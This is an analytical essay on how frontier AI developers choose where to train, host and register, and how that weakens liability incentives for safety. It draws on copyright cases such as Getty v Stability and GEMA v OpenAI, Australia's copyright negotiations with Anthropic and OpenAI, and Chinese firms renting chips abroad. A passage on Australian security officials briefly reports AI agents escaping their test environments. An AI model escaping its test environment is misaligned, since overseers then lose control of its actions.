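# Jurisdictional Arbitrage by Frontier AI Developers and Its Effect on Safety Incentives

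## How location affects a developer's reasons to be careful

Jurisdictional arbitrage is the practice of placing an activity or a company under one legal system to escape or soften the rules of another. Shipowners do this when they choose which country to register a ship in, and multinational companies do it when they choose a tax residence. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have many opportunities to do it because they can easily split their work between countries. A developer can train a model in one country, run it on computers in a second, register the company in a third and serve users nearly everywhere.

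Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, is one reason companies have to prevent harm. A developer that expects to pay will spend money on testing and safeguards. When the victim and the developer are under different legal systems, the developer is less likely to have to pay, so it has less reason to spend. Legal economists have worked out fairly exactly how much this weakens the incentive.

A developer that builds a data centre abroad because electricity is cheap there, or because it can get chips or engineers, is doing ordinary business rather than arbitrage, even if the local law happens to be lax. A rough test is whether the move would still make sense if both countries had the same law, though few moves pass or fail it cleanly. OpenAI told the British government in 2025 that companies decide where to train on the basis of "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance".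 *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes this statement as an example of industry lobbying. Only the first and last of these factors have to do with arbitrage. Anthropic warned Washington in the same year that American developers might have to relocate overseas, but its complaint was about energy supply. And when 43% of British founders told the industry group Tech Nation that they were considering moving their headquarters abroad, the group pointed to shortages of AI talent and growth capital. Figures on relocation therefore overstate the amount of arbitrage, probably by a lot.

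Arbitrage need not break any law. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) use the word "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law, defeats its purpose and saves money. As one precedent, they cite Chrysler, which imported a 2001 vehicle as a passenger car to pay a lower tax, then removed the rear seats so that it counted as a light truck under looser environmental rules. They apply the idea to the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law on AI systems and general-purpose models, but concede that there is little record so far of avoision under that law.

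### What a developer can place, and where

A developer has five main choices of location or form, and it can make each of them separately.

- **Where it trains the model.** The law of that place may govern the copying of books, pictures and personal data for training.
- **Where it hosts the model.** The host is the company whose computers run the model or store its files for download. A court that cannot reach the developer can sometimes give orders to the host.
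- **Where it registers the company.** This usually fixes the home courts, and often the country where the assets are.
- **Which subsidiary signs the contract with users.** A subsidiary or office can amount to an establishment, a lasting presence that brings the company under a local regulator. The contract itself may limit what users can claim. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) notes that sellers of AI legal help frequently write such limits into their terms.
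- **Whether it releases the weights.** An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that developers of such models often cannot monitor their use, and that others can strip out the safeguards with little computing power. The developer cannot call the copies back.

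Moving only a developer's headquarters or its training may change very little. The AI Act covers models that a company places on the EU market and systems whose output people use in the EU, even if the developer is based or trains its models elsewhere. It also requires many foreign providers to appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU that acts for them. Yew and colleagues expect companies to try instead to distance their products from the EU market, which is harder to do while still selling to Europeans.

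### The powers to make rules, to judge and to enforce

Lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction into three powers. The power to make rules determines whether the state's law covers the conduct, the power to judge determines whether its courts or regulators may decide the case, and the power to enforce determines whether it can compel payment or obedience. A state normally has all three within its own territory, but across a border it can have some without the others.

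Suppose a chatbot falsely tells users in one country that a local doctor was convicted of fraud. The developer is in another country and has no office, staff or bank account in the doctor's. The law in the doctor's country covers damage to reputation suffered there, and a court there awards damages. If the developer doesn't pay, the court's officers have nothing to seize. The doctor must then ask a court in the developer's country to collect the money, which it will do only if its own law allows. European regulators have had the same problem collecting fines from Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company with no assets in Europe.

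Claimants can also face uncertainty much earlier. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) describes an Australian regional mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. It was unclear which country's courts could hear the claim and whose law applied, and he did not go through with it. People drop purely domestic defamation claims too, so the episode is weak evidence that the border was the reason. It is better evidence that cross-border claimants have to pay lawyers to answer extra questions. In another of Tran's cases, which involves more parties, a South-East Asian firm builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model, and the chatbot gives wrong advice. The local firm's responsibility is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled.

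Most governments face this problem, since nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer and so must govern models from companies they "cannot license or tax". Such a government may still control market access, meaning the permission or practical ability to offer a service in the country. Threatening to withdraw that access can substitute for enforcement power if the developer wants to keep the market and the country can actually block the product.

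### What liability is worth as a reason for care

The standard account of liability as an incentive owes much to the legal economist Steven Shavell, and *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) sets out its simplest form. A party spends an amount x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, the party pays for every accident it causes, so it bears that same total and chooses the best level of care out of self-interest. Under the negligence rule, which is more common, it pays only if its care fell short of a standard that the court sets. If the court sets the standard well, the party meets it, because it then owes no damages.

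Both results assume that whoever owes money pays it. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, dropped that assumption. A party now minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where q is the probability that someone sues after a harm, y is the party's assets, and min(h, y) is the lesser of harm and assets. If q is below one, or the assets are smaller than the harm, the party takes too little care. Shavell had in mind pollution and health risks, where victims struggle to trace the source or each suffers too little to bother. A border has a similar effect, and it goes on having it after the victim has sued. So for cross-border harm it makes sense to let q stand for the whole route from injury to payment: the collection probability, meaning the chance that a harm the developer caused ends in the developer paying for it. For a single precaution, and a developer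 with ample assets, the rule under strict liability is then short. The developer takes the precaution if

cost of the precaution < fall in accident risk × harm × collection probability

Suppose a precaution costs $1m and cuts the risk of a $100m harm from 2% to 0.5%. It prevents $1.5m of expected harm, so it is worth taking. But the developer counts only the harm it expects to pay for, so the precaution saves it money only if the probability of collecting damages from it is above two thirds.

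If the victim is abroad, a claim faces four hurdles. The victim's own law must apply, a court must take the case, the victim must serve papers on the defendant and obtain evidence, and the victim must collect the judgment. If 90% of the remaining claims clear each hurdle, about 66% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) clear all four. The precaution then saves the developer about $984,000, which is less than it costs, so the developer drops it. The example is deliberately close to the threshold. The precaution would be worth its cost if 91% of the remaining claims cleared each hurdle, or if there were three hurdles instead of four. Nobody in the example is lawless and no single obstacle is large, but the obstacles' effects multiply, so reforming any one step can be enough to make the precaution worthwhile again.

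A developer's incentive to take precautions depends on the liability rule. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that negligence gives a stronger incentive than strict liability, since a careful party escapes liability altogether. In the example, a developer without the precaution expects to pay 2% of $100m times the collection probability, while a developer with it expects to pay no damages, so the precaution is worth its cost when that probability is above 50%. At 66%, the developer would take it. But Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, object that this leaves out causation, because a careless party can defend itself by showing that the accident would have happened anyway. In the example, this defence covers the 0.5% risk that would remain even with the precaution. The developer then expects to pay only for the other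 1.5%, which raises the threshold back to two thirds. The objection has some force for AI systems, where it is often hard to show what a missing safeguard would have prevented.

### Defendants who cannot pay

A defendant is judgment-proof if a claimant cannot make it pay because its assets are too small or out of reach. In Shavell's example, a party with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability exactly as it would treat a $30,000 one, because others bear the remaining $70,000. Such a party also has little reason to buy liability insurance, since most of the premium would cover losses it would not otherwise bear.

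Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish between small assets and a low probability of collection, which writers had long treated as the same thing. Limited assets cap what a party pays, whereas a chance of escaping the claim reduces the expected payment by a percentage. A developer with only $66m and a rich developer facing a 66% collection probability have the same incentive to make a $100m accident less likely, because each expects to pay $66m if it happens. For a $20m accident, the first developer would pay in full, while the second would still expect to pay only 66%. A precaution that would shrink a disaster from $100m to $70m saves the first developer nothing, because it loses all its assets either way, but the second expects to save almost $20m if the disaster happens.

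A developer's choice of location can make victims less likely to collect damages and can cap the amount they collect. Putting assets beyond the reach of a victim's courts lowers the chance of collection, while having a thinly funded subsidiary run the risky part of the business creates a cap. For the largest developers, a cap would matter only in a catastrophe, so the lower chance of collection is the more everyday concern. For young companies, a cap can matter even when the harm is smaller. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* calls AI legal services a classic judgment-proof problem because early-stage firms with limited funds often provide them.

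Shavell considered remedies including minimum assets, criminal penalties, compulsory insurance and "piercing the corporate veil", or making a parent company pay for its subsidiary. The last is the most direct remedy when a subsidiary has few assets, though a foreign parent can be as hard to reach as the subsidiary. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that financial requirements can also exclude firms that should be allowed to operate. Direct regulation is the remaining option. In Shavell's 1983 model, safety regulation works better than liability once the chance of suit or the firm's assets are low enough, and adding liability brings no further gain. But the model assumes that a party must meet the safety standard before it may act, and a foreign regulator can require this only if it controls market access.

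Companies also have reasons other than liability to be careful. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market pressure reinforces the law when a product harms its buyers, but does far less to protect strangers. Trout works for an AI insurance company and recommends insurance, but the distinction between buyers and strangers is old. A low chance of collecting damages therefore weakens a developer's incentive to be careful most when the victims are not its customers. Trout also finds that competition for market share in frontier AI draws research spending away from safety, a pressure that exists wherever the company is based.

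### One model, many countries

Now suppose the harm is split between two countries, with 60% in the developer's home country, where the collection probability is 0.9, and 40% abroad, where it is 0.3. The average collection probability is 0.54 + 0.12, or 66% again, so the $1m precaution saves the developer only $990,000 and the developer drops it. People at home lose the protection too, even though their courts work well enough that the developer would have kept the precaution if all the harm had fallen there.

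This happens because the precaution is part of the model. If a developer removes instructions for making weapons from the training data, or trains the model to refuse certain requests, the change applies to every user everywhere. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children: training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce it, and people may then produce it wherever the model is available. The developer therefore makes a single decision about such a precaution, based on an average across jurisdictions, which can help users as well as hurt them. If the probability of collecting damages abroad rose from 0.3 to 0.32, the precaution would be worth its cost to the developer, and everyone would benefit. If home's share of the harm were 70%, the precaution would be worth its cost without any change in the law, and even foreigners with little chance of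 collecting damages would benefit.

Other precautions work country by country, such as a filter on the local version of an app, an age check, or a team that handles complaints in the local language. Suppose the same $1m is split between home and abroad in proportion to the harm. The home part costs $600,000 and saves the developer $810,000, so the developer pays for it. The foreign part costs $400,000 and saves the developer only $180,000, so the developer leaves it out. The precaution then protects only people at home, even though the foreign part would have prevented $600,000 of expected harm.

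### Two predictions

Two well-known predictions about mobile companies conflict. One is a race to the bottom, in which companies move, or threaten to move, to wherever the rules are loosest, and governments loosen their own rules to keep them. The other is the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the tendency of a large, strict market to set the rule for everyone, because companies find it cheaper to follow one demanding standard than to follow several.

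With the same numbers, a developer that faces a collection probability of 0.9 takes the precaution and expects to spend $1.45m, including the damages it will still pay. If it could lower that probability to 0.3, it would skip the precaution and expect to pay $600,000. The $850,000 it would save is the incentive behind the race, and the expected harm to other people would rise from $500,000 to $2m.

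Evidence that companies act on such calculations comes mostly from outside frontier AI. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) considers the sale of digital tokens after American regulators took a harder line in July 2017. Issuers could sell from anywhere and relocate cheaply, and Europe had not tightened its rules to match, so a shift to Europe was to be expected. Registering an AI company abroad may be as easy, but moving a data centre is harder. Within the EU, *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that some developers will choose whichever national sandbox, a scheme for testing products under a regulator's supervision, looks least strict. OpenAI has warned the American government of "regulatory arbitrage" towards lax countries, but a company that wants lighter rules has good reason to give that warning even if it would never move.

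There is more evidence of governments loosening or delaying AI rules. Abiri describes the United States revoking its AI safeguards in 2025, Britain delaying an AI bill for fear of deterring investment, and China dropping a blanket licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI. However, rivalry between the United States and China explains much of this, and company relocation explains little. China also kept its security assessments and content rules.

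Abiri disputes three premises of the case for deregulation: that a lead in AI lasts, that safety rules slow developers down badly, and that racing ahead without them makes a country more secure. The second premise bears on location. He argues that industry and its allies overstate the cost of compliance, and if the cost is low, a developer would save little by moving to avoid the rules. He cites the British financial regulator's sandbox, which cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. He also cites American drug approval, where the median review fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress introduced industry fees and later reforms. A review of 58 studies, he says, found that environmental rules tend to spur innovation. He concedes that badly designed rules are expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 crisis, raised banks' costs by more than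 $50bn a year, and 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs.

The argument works well against the claim that regulation always cripples an industry, but less well as a forecast of where AI developers will go. Most of the examples come from other industries, and several show that a regulator became faster, not that operating under regulation costs less than operating without it. Firms in regulatory sandboxes may have attracted investors because they were better firms to begin with. Even if compliance costs little, a company would still gain from moving by avoiding damages it would otherwise expect to pay.

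Yew and colleagues cite compliance costs under the AI Act of up to €400,000 for an AI system, or as much as 17% on top of development costs. The two figures match only for a project that costs about €2.4m, far below the budget of a frontier model. For a frontier developer, €400,000 is trivial, but 17% would be a serious sum. Under either estimate, fines of up to €35m or 7% of worldwide revenue for the gravest breaches give any company the EU can make pay a reason to comply.

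The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, is the best precedent for the Brussels effect. Companies rebuilt their systems for storing and handling data to comply with it, then saw no point in keeping a weaker system for everyone else. Whether AI will follow this pattern again depends on whether precautions are built into the model or applied country by country. Schwab and colleagues report both sides. Christoph (2026) argues that developers can easily vary AI compliance by market because only the paperwork changes, not the model. A developer can give Europeans full risk assessments and give others the minimum. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where the rules may come to require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda (2025) argues instead that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model as a whole and that separate versions for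 each market would cost too much, so the code becomes the worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it.

Iradukunda seems to have the stronger economic argument for dangerous capabilities, and Christoph for disclosure. Anton Leicht, whose view Schwab and colleagues also describe, raises a harder, political objection. He argues that the EU has repeatedly delayed the AI Act, that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that Europe's earlier technology rules spread abroad because few people outside Europe were paying attention, which is no longer true. A strict market raises standards elsewhere only while companies believe it will enforce its rules. The other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer offer no obvious substitute for the EU. Of the provisions Schwab and colleagues mapped, 22% are in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU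 legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

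## Choosing where to train: Getty Images v Stability AI and the Australian copyright dispute

Copyright gives the most direct evidence that law affects where developers train. A developer has to copy books, songs or pictures before training a model on them, and courts normally judge copying by the law of the country where it happens. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *German Court Decides U.S. Copyright Claims* explains that a court usually applies the law of the country for which the owner claims protection, and can usually hear claims against a foreign company only for infringements in the court's own country. A developer that copies works in one country therefore mainly has to satisfy that country's copyright law, wherever the authors live.

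Countries differ in how far they let developers copy works for training. Since 2019 Japan has allowed copying for data analysis, including by businesses, unless it unreasonably harms the copyright owner. Singapore adopted a similar exception in 2021 for anyone with lawful access to the works. The EU allows commercial copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has opted out. Britain's exception covers only non-commercial research, and Australia has no exception for training. American developers rely on fair use, a general defence that courts apply case by case.

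### An English company that trained abroad

In January 2023 the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, alleging that Stability had copied millions of photographs to train its open-weight image generator, Stable Diffusion. Stability is an English company, so the court had the power to judge the case and enforce the result, but it was unclear whether English law covered the conduct. Stability said that all the copying for training took place on computers it rented from Amazon outside the United Kingdom, as recorded in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025).

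Getty dropped the claim about training only at the end of the trial, in June 2025, when it accepted that there was no evidence of training in Britain. Stability had asked the court to throw the claim out two years earlier, but the judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, had refused. In a follow-up ruling in December 2025, the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she dismissed the claim and remarked on the "vast expense" of pursuing it so far. She also had Getty's abandonment of the claim recorded in the order, so that nobody could later say the court had decided the point. A claimant has to find out where the developer trained its model, and this is one of the hurdles that lower the collection probability.

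Stability may well have chosen Amazon's computers for their price or capacity, without considering copyright, but their location still removed the largest part of the case against the company.

Getty also relied on a British law that forbids importing an article for business if the importer knows, or has reason to believe, that it is an "infringing copy". An article from abroad counts as one if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. The law covers pirated discs shipped from a country with weaker law, and Getty argued that it also covered a model whose weights people download in Britain.

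The judge accepted half of this argument. She held that an article need not be a physical object, since people now store copies in the cloud. But an infringing copy must have contained the work at some point. In an earlier case, a computer memory chip had been an infringing copy only for the fraction of a second that it held one of Sony's works. She found that Stable Diffusion had never contained a copyrighted work. Training altered its weights, but they stored patterns rather than pictures. An expert witness pointed out that the dataset took up around 220 terabytes, about 64,000 times as much as the 3.44 gigabytes of weights in the early versions. Getty's barrister warned that companies could infringe copyright abroad and import the results. The judge replied that Parliament could not have meant the rule to cover a model that was not a copy.

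The judge's findings of fact would matter even if she were wrong about the law. On those findings, downloads of the weights to British computers, perhaps millions in all, would count as imports. Using DreamStudio, Stability's service for running the model on servers abroad, would not, because no copy of the model reaches the user. A Getty win on appeal would therefore expose developers that release their weights to this claim, but not those that both train and host abroad. Most of the leading American models are available only as hosted services.

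Getty did win part of its trade mark claim, because some versions of the model had generated images carrying its watermarks for users in Britain. It also got most of what it wanted from a separate claim about infringing images that the model produced, which it dropped after Stability blocked the prompts in question. The place of training did not prevent either result.

The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which no court had considered for an AI model, but refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* that the Court of Appeal would hear the case in the week of 9 November 2026. The appeal does not cover the abandoned claim about training.

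### Copies inside the model

A week after the London judgment, a Munich court reached a very different result. Stokholm's *AI training meets copyright law* reports that it ruled against OpenAI on 11 November 2025 for using song lyrics by nine German authors. The claimant was GEMA, which collects royalties for more than 100,000 composers, lyricists and publishers. According to the law firm Freshfields, the court reasoned that if a model produces lyrics that were in its training data, this is evidence that the model contains a copy of them. On that view, the infringement continues after training in the model that the company offers to Germans, so training abroad is no defence.

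The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Getty never argued that Stable Diffusion had memorised its photographs, although the experts on both sides agreed that such models can memorise images. Both parties therefore accepted that the model stored no copies, and the English judge applied her test on that basis. If Getty had proved memorisation, it might have won under the same test.

Memorisation is also a much narrower basis for liability than training. A model may learn from millions of works but memorise only a small fraction, and the owners of the rest get nothing from the Munich approach. Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data, since the experts in Getty's case identified duplication as its main presumed cause. Conventus Law's *Germany landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court* notes that the German court made providers responsible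 for preventing further infringements. It suggests they could do so with filters, licences or retraining, and a developer would presumably try filters first.

OpenAI's appeal was still pending on 19 August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), and the case could still go to the EU's Court of Justice. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to that court suggested in November 2026 that Google could be liable when its Gemini model reproduces news articles. The judges don't have to follow the adviser, but if they do, Google too could be liable for what its model produces, regardless of where it trained the model.

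On 31 July 2026 the Munich court ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company with an AI music generator, and this time it also judged the training in the United States. A German statute lets a collecting society bring all its claims against one infringer in a single court, and the judges read this as covering foreign infringements. They applied American copyright law over 31 pages of a 137-page judgment and rejected the fair use defence. Suno had argued that a Munich court had no jurisdiction to assess fair use, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* reports that the court ordered the company to stop copying the works for training in the United States.

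*Throwing comity to the wind* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) criticises the ruling for reaching beyond Germany's borders; comity is the respect that one country's courts show for the law and courts of another. The judges had the power to decide the case, but GEMA may need an American court to enforce the order if Suno ignores it in America. The judgment can also be appealed. The statute helps only collecting societies, so a photographer or newspaper suing alone could not use it.

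### The AI Act's copyright rule

The EU has also tried to close the gap by setting conditions on market access. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for authors' opt-outs. According to recital 106, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act, this duty applies to anyone who places such a model on the EU market, wherever the copying for training took place. The recital is unusually direct for a legal text in addressing jurisdictional arbitrage, stating that no provider should gain an advantage in Europe by following lower copyright standards elsewhere.

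The main objection is that recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot create duties that its articles don't contain. The article requires only a policy to comply with EU copyright law. If that law does not govern copying in Japan or Texas, a developer can argue that its policy need not cover copying there. Another objection, based on sovereignty, is that Japan has chosen to allow training without permission, and Europe would be penalising a company for copying that was lawful where it happened. The usual reply is that the EU is only setting conditions for selling in Europe, as it does for imported toys or cars. That is a fair answer to the sovereignty objection, but it doesn't fix the drafting. Even if the rule works as intended, it is enforced by regulators and gives authors no payment for past training.

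### Australia's negotiations with Anthropic and OpenAI

Australia's government ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining in October 2025. The Productivity Commission, its economic advisory body, had raised the idea, and creative and media industries had fiercely opposed it. Officials then consulted on ways to pay rights holders, such as a statutory licence with set payments or collective licences through copyright societies.

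A Treasury briefing note became public in July 2026. According to Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026), Anthropic had told the government that its proposed investment of A$21.6bn (US$15bn) in model development and data centres was "contingent on clarity of copyright settings". The company wanted certainty about what it would owe, particularly to a "long tail" of small rights holders who are hard to find and license individually, but it did not ask for an outright exemption. Treasury officials were unconvinced by its argument that training counts as fair use in the United States, noting that the question was unsettled, with an estimated 81 AI copyright lawsuits before American courts in February 2026. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5bn, or about $3,000 a book, to settle one case over pirated copies, although the judge held that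 training on lawfully acquired books was not in itself an infringement.

David Pocock, an independent senator, alleged that ministers were considering giving developers a copyright carve-out in return for at least A$50bn of data centres and about A$350m a year for a creative fund. He called it "the ultimate dirty deal", and the government said his description was inaccurate. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia AI copyright fight*, reports that the proposed carve-out had split the governing Labor party. On 15 July the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave a speech on AI that left copyright unresolved. In *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026), the law firm Gilbert + Tobin interpreted the government as signalling that creators should keep control over the use and value of their work.

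OpenAI was blunter than Anthropic. In September, its vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, said the company could not build a training centre in Australia "if the copyright law is as it exists", according to Mediaweek's *OpenAI's Australian AI pitch comes with a copyright catch* (2026). OpenAI would not discuss such a centre's energy needs until the government had dealt with copyright.

On 15 September Pocock tabled confidential government proposals in the Senate. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two options:

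- A developer could train on any Australian material without digital protection, once it had made financial deals with enough rights companies.
- A developer could sign deals with collecting societies and similar organisations, which would give it access to a whole field such as music, including work by people who had never joined.

Creators who objected would have to protect their work digitally under either option. The shadow attorney general, Michaelia Cash, called the plan "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on". The government had said it would not introduce such an exception. It replied that it was still consulting and wanted creators to have both control and compensation.

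Three days later, the security services backed the outcome the developers wanted. Abigail Bradshaw, head of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, told a parliamentary inquiry that training frontier models in Australia would bring significant security benefits. According to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026), she complained that the agency was learning about AI agents escaping from their test environments largely from the media and from voluntary conversations with the companies. She suggested that the government could force companies training in Australia to give it early access to new models, to test them and propose safety improvements. Another official said the government wanted "access and influence" with companies that trained there.

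### The arguments over Australian copyright

The developers' best argument is that they need legal certainty. If a company trains in Australia, Australian law governs all the copying it does there, including copying of foreign works. A large training set contains material from too many owners for a company to negotiate with each, and any owner it misses could sue. Japan and Singapore have statutory exceptions, and the United States has at least some rulings in the developers' favour. But the need for certainty doesn't establish that training should be free, because a company would also know what it owed under a statutory licence with a fixed price.

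Creators argue that developers are asking them to give up property to benefit some of the world's richest companies. Dean Ormston, who runs the music licensing body APRA AMCOS, accused AI companies of using their scale to escape an obligation to pay, "one country at a time". He was happy for them to train in Australia under licence, saying, "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price." Eighteen media and creative organisations had argued in May that voluntary deals were working in news, music and publishing. One musician told senators that an opt-out would leave individual artists to face billion-dollar companies alone.

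The current law affects where the copying happens but does not keep creators' work out of the models, which is the weakness in their position. Stanciuc points out that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are already trained on the same Australian work. An official from the Attorney-General's Department told the inquiry that Australian rights holders currently had "very limited control and payment", and that attracting training to Australia would give the government more leverage over the terms.

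### Bargaining without moving

The option of training elsewhere limits what Australian creators can charge. Suppose a developer would save A$200m by training in Australia instead of at its best site abroad, because land and power are cheaper, and would face no copyright costs abroad. If Australian licences cost A$150m, the developer builds in Australia and the creators collect A$150m. If the licences cost A$250m, it trains abroad and they collect nothing. The creators can therefore charge at most A$200m, however valuable their work is for training. If American courts made the developer pay A$300m for the same training in the United States, that limit would rise to A$500m, so Australian creators have a financial interest in American copyright cases even when they are not parties to them.

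The threat to train elsewhere is credible because carrying it out costs a company little. Abiri cites 2023 press reports that OpenAI might leave the EU if its rules proved too onerous, but leaving a market means giving up the revenue from it. A company that declines to train in Australia can still sell to Australians and train where it already does. It can even invest in data centres there. Anthropic has signed a lease for part of a proposed A$32bn data-centre hub in Queensland, and Information Age reports that the company is expected to use it to run its models, not to train them, unless the law changes. If so, Australia would get only the part of the business that copyright doesn't obstruct, which would be better evidence of the law's influence than the companies' own warnings.

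The Australian government's position shifted without any developer having to move. In October 2025 it ruled out a copyright exception, but by September 2026 it was consulting on two schemes that would allow training by default, and it was still doing so late that month. Pressure from developers does not fully explain the shift, because the Productivity Commission had raised the idea independently and the security agencies had their own reasons. The episode does not fit easily with Abiri's claim that investment flows towards regulated markets. Anthropic's request for certainty gives the claim some support, but OpenAI objected to what the law required.

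### Does the same apply to safety?

The copyright dispute carries over to safety only in part, because copyright liability arises from training, while most safety harm comes from use. If a chatbot gives a patient in Sydney dangerous medical advice, the injury happens in Sydney whether the developer trained the model in Texas or Tokyo. Moving the training would do little to weaken the patient's claim. Getty's partial win on trade marks followed the same logic. A country that wants to attract training can relax its copyright law for copying done on its soil. It cannot waive the claims of people the model injures in other countries, so an offer of lax safety liability is worth much less.

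Copyright is a closer comparison for safety rules that apply during development, such as duties to test a model before release, guard its weights or report an escape. If no training happens in a country, its government can impose these rules only by threatening market access. Bradshaw's proposal for compulsory early access depends on first attracting training to Australia, and a company that can stay away because of copyright law can do the same over testing requirements. It would have less reason to, since letting a government test a model probably costs far less than licensing an entire training set. The government gains leverage once the company has built a data centre, which can't be moved, but the company could still use the centre to run existing models and train the next one elsewhere.

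## Renting computing power abroad: Chinese developers in South-East Asia and American developers in the Gulf

Australia's copyright law gave developers a reason to train elsewhere, but American export controls gave Chinese developers a much stronger one. Since October 2022 the United States has increasingly restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China on national-security grounds. The controls are unrelated to compensating victims, but they show how quickly developers can move training when a law leaves them little choice.

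The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported in November that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres. Offshore training had grown steadily since April, when Washington restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made specially for China, according to OODA Loop's *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*. A data-centre operator in Singapore said it was "an obvious choice to come here" for access to the best chips. DeepSeek stayed in China. It had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the restrictions and worked closely with Chinese chipmakers, according to *Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI training to Southeast Asia amid US chip bans* (2025).

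### Suitcases, shell companies and server racks

Huang and Lin (2025) describe one such move in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*. In March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data, which might have taken months to send over the internet. The engineers' employer, which the article does not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. The engineers later flew home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

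The company had first used the same data centre in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors began checking more strictly who used their chips, the data centre asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity instead, which both thought might attract less scrutiny. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. Preparation in China took the most time, more than eight weeks, because the engineers knew they could not easily make big changes once the data had left the country.

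Other deals were larger and more open. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, rented 2,304 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server builder based in the United States. Aivres found INF Tech as a customer before the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat agreed to buy the servers for about $100m. The servers were in place by October 2025.

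In March 2026 Reuters relayed a report that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a South-East Asian firm, to install about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia at a cost of more than $2.5bn. Aolani would own and run the cluster, but it had only about $100m of hardware at the time. Tom's Hardware said it was unclear who was paying for the expansion (*China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*). ByteDance also wanted the chips to serve customers outside China, so it might have built some of this capacity abroad anyway.

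### Why renting was lawful when buying was not

Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains the gap, which came from the wording of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act lets the government control the "export, re-export, and in-country transfer" of items, meaning goods, software and technology. For a Chinese developer, the law then worked as follows:

1. A chip is an item, so sending an advanced one to China required a licence.
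2. The developer could not get round this by buying through a foreign subsidiary. Since 2023 the licence requirement had also covered buyers whose parent company had its headquarters in China.
3. A Malaysian or Indonesian cloud company with no Chinese parent could buy the same chips without a licence.
4. If the cloud company then rented them out, the chips stayed where they were. The developer sent in data and took out a trained model, and no controlled chip went to China.

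Developers could also take the trained model back to their home country. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put some model weights on the export control list and limited chip sales by country, but the Trump administration never enforced it.

The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025) pointed out that Malaysia's own trade-control law did not list servers with Nvidia chips, so operators could rent them to almost anyone. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports about the hard drives, according to Fortune (2025). Singapore said it had no legal duty to enforce other countries' export controls, but would not condone businesses using their links with Singapore to avoid them.

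Renting always carried some legal risk. Freshfields warns that remote access can itself transfer controlled technology, and that Americans who help certain customers may need a licence. The American government had also warned companies, in guidance issued in May 2025, to guard against customers using their chips to train Chinese models.

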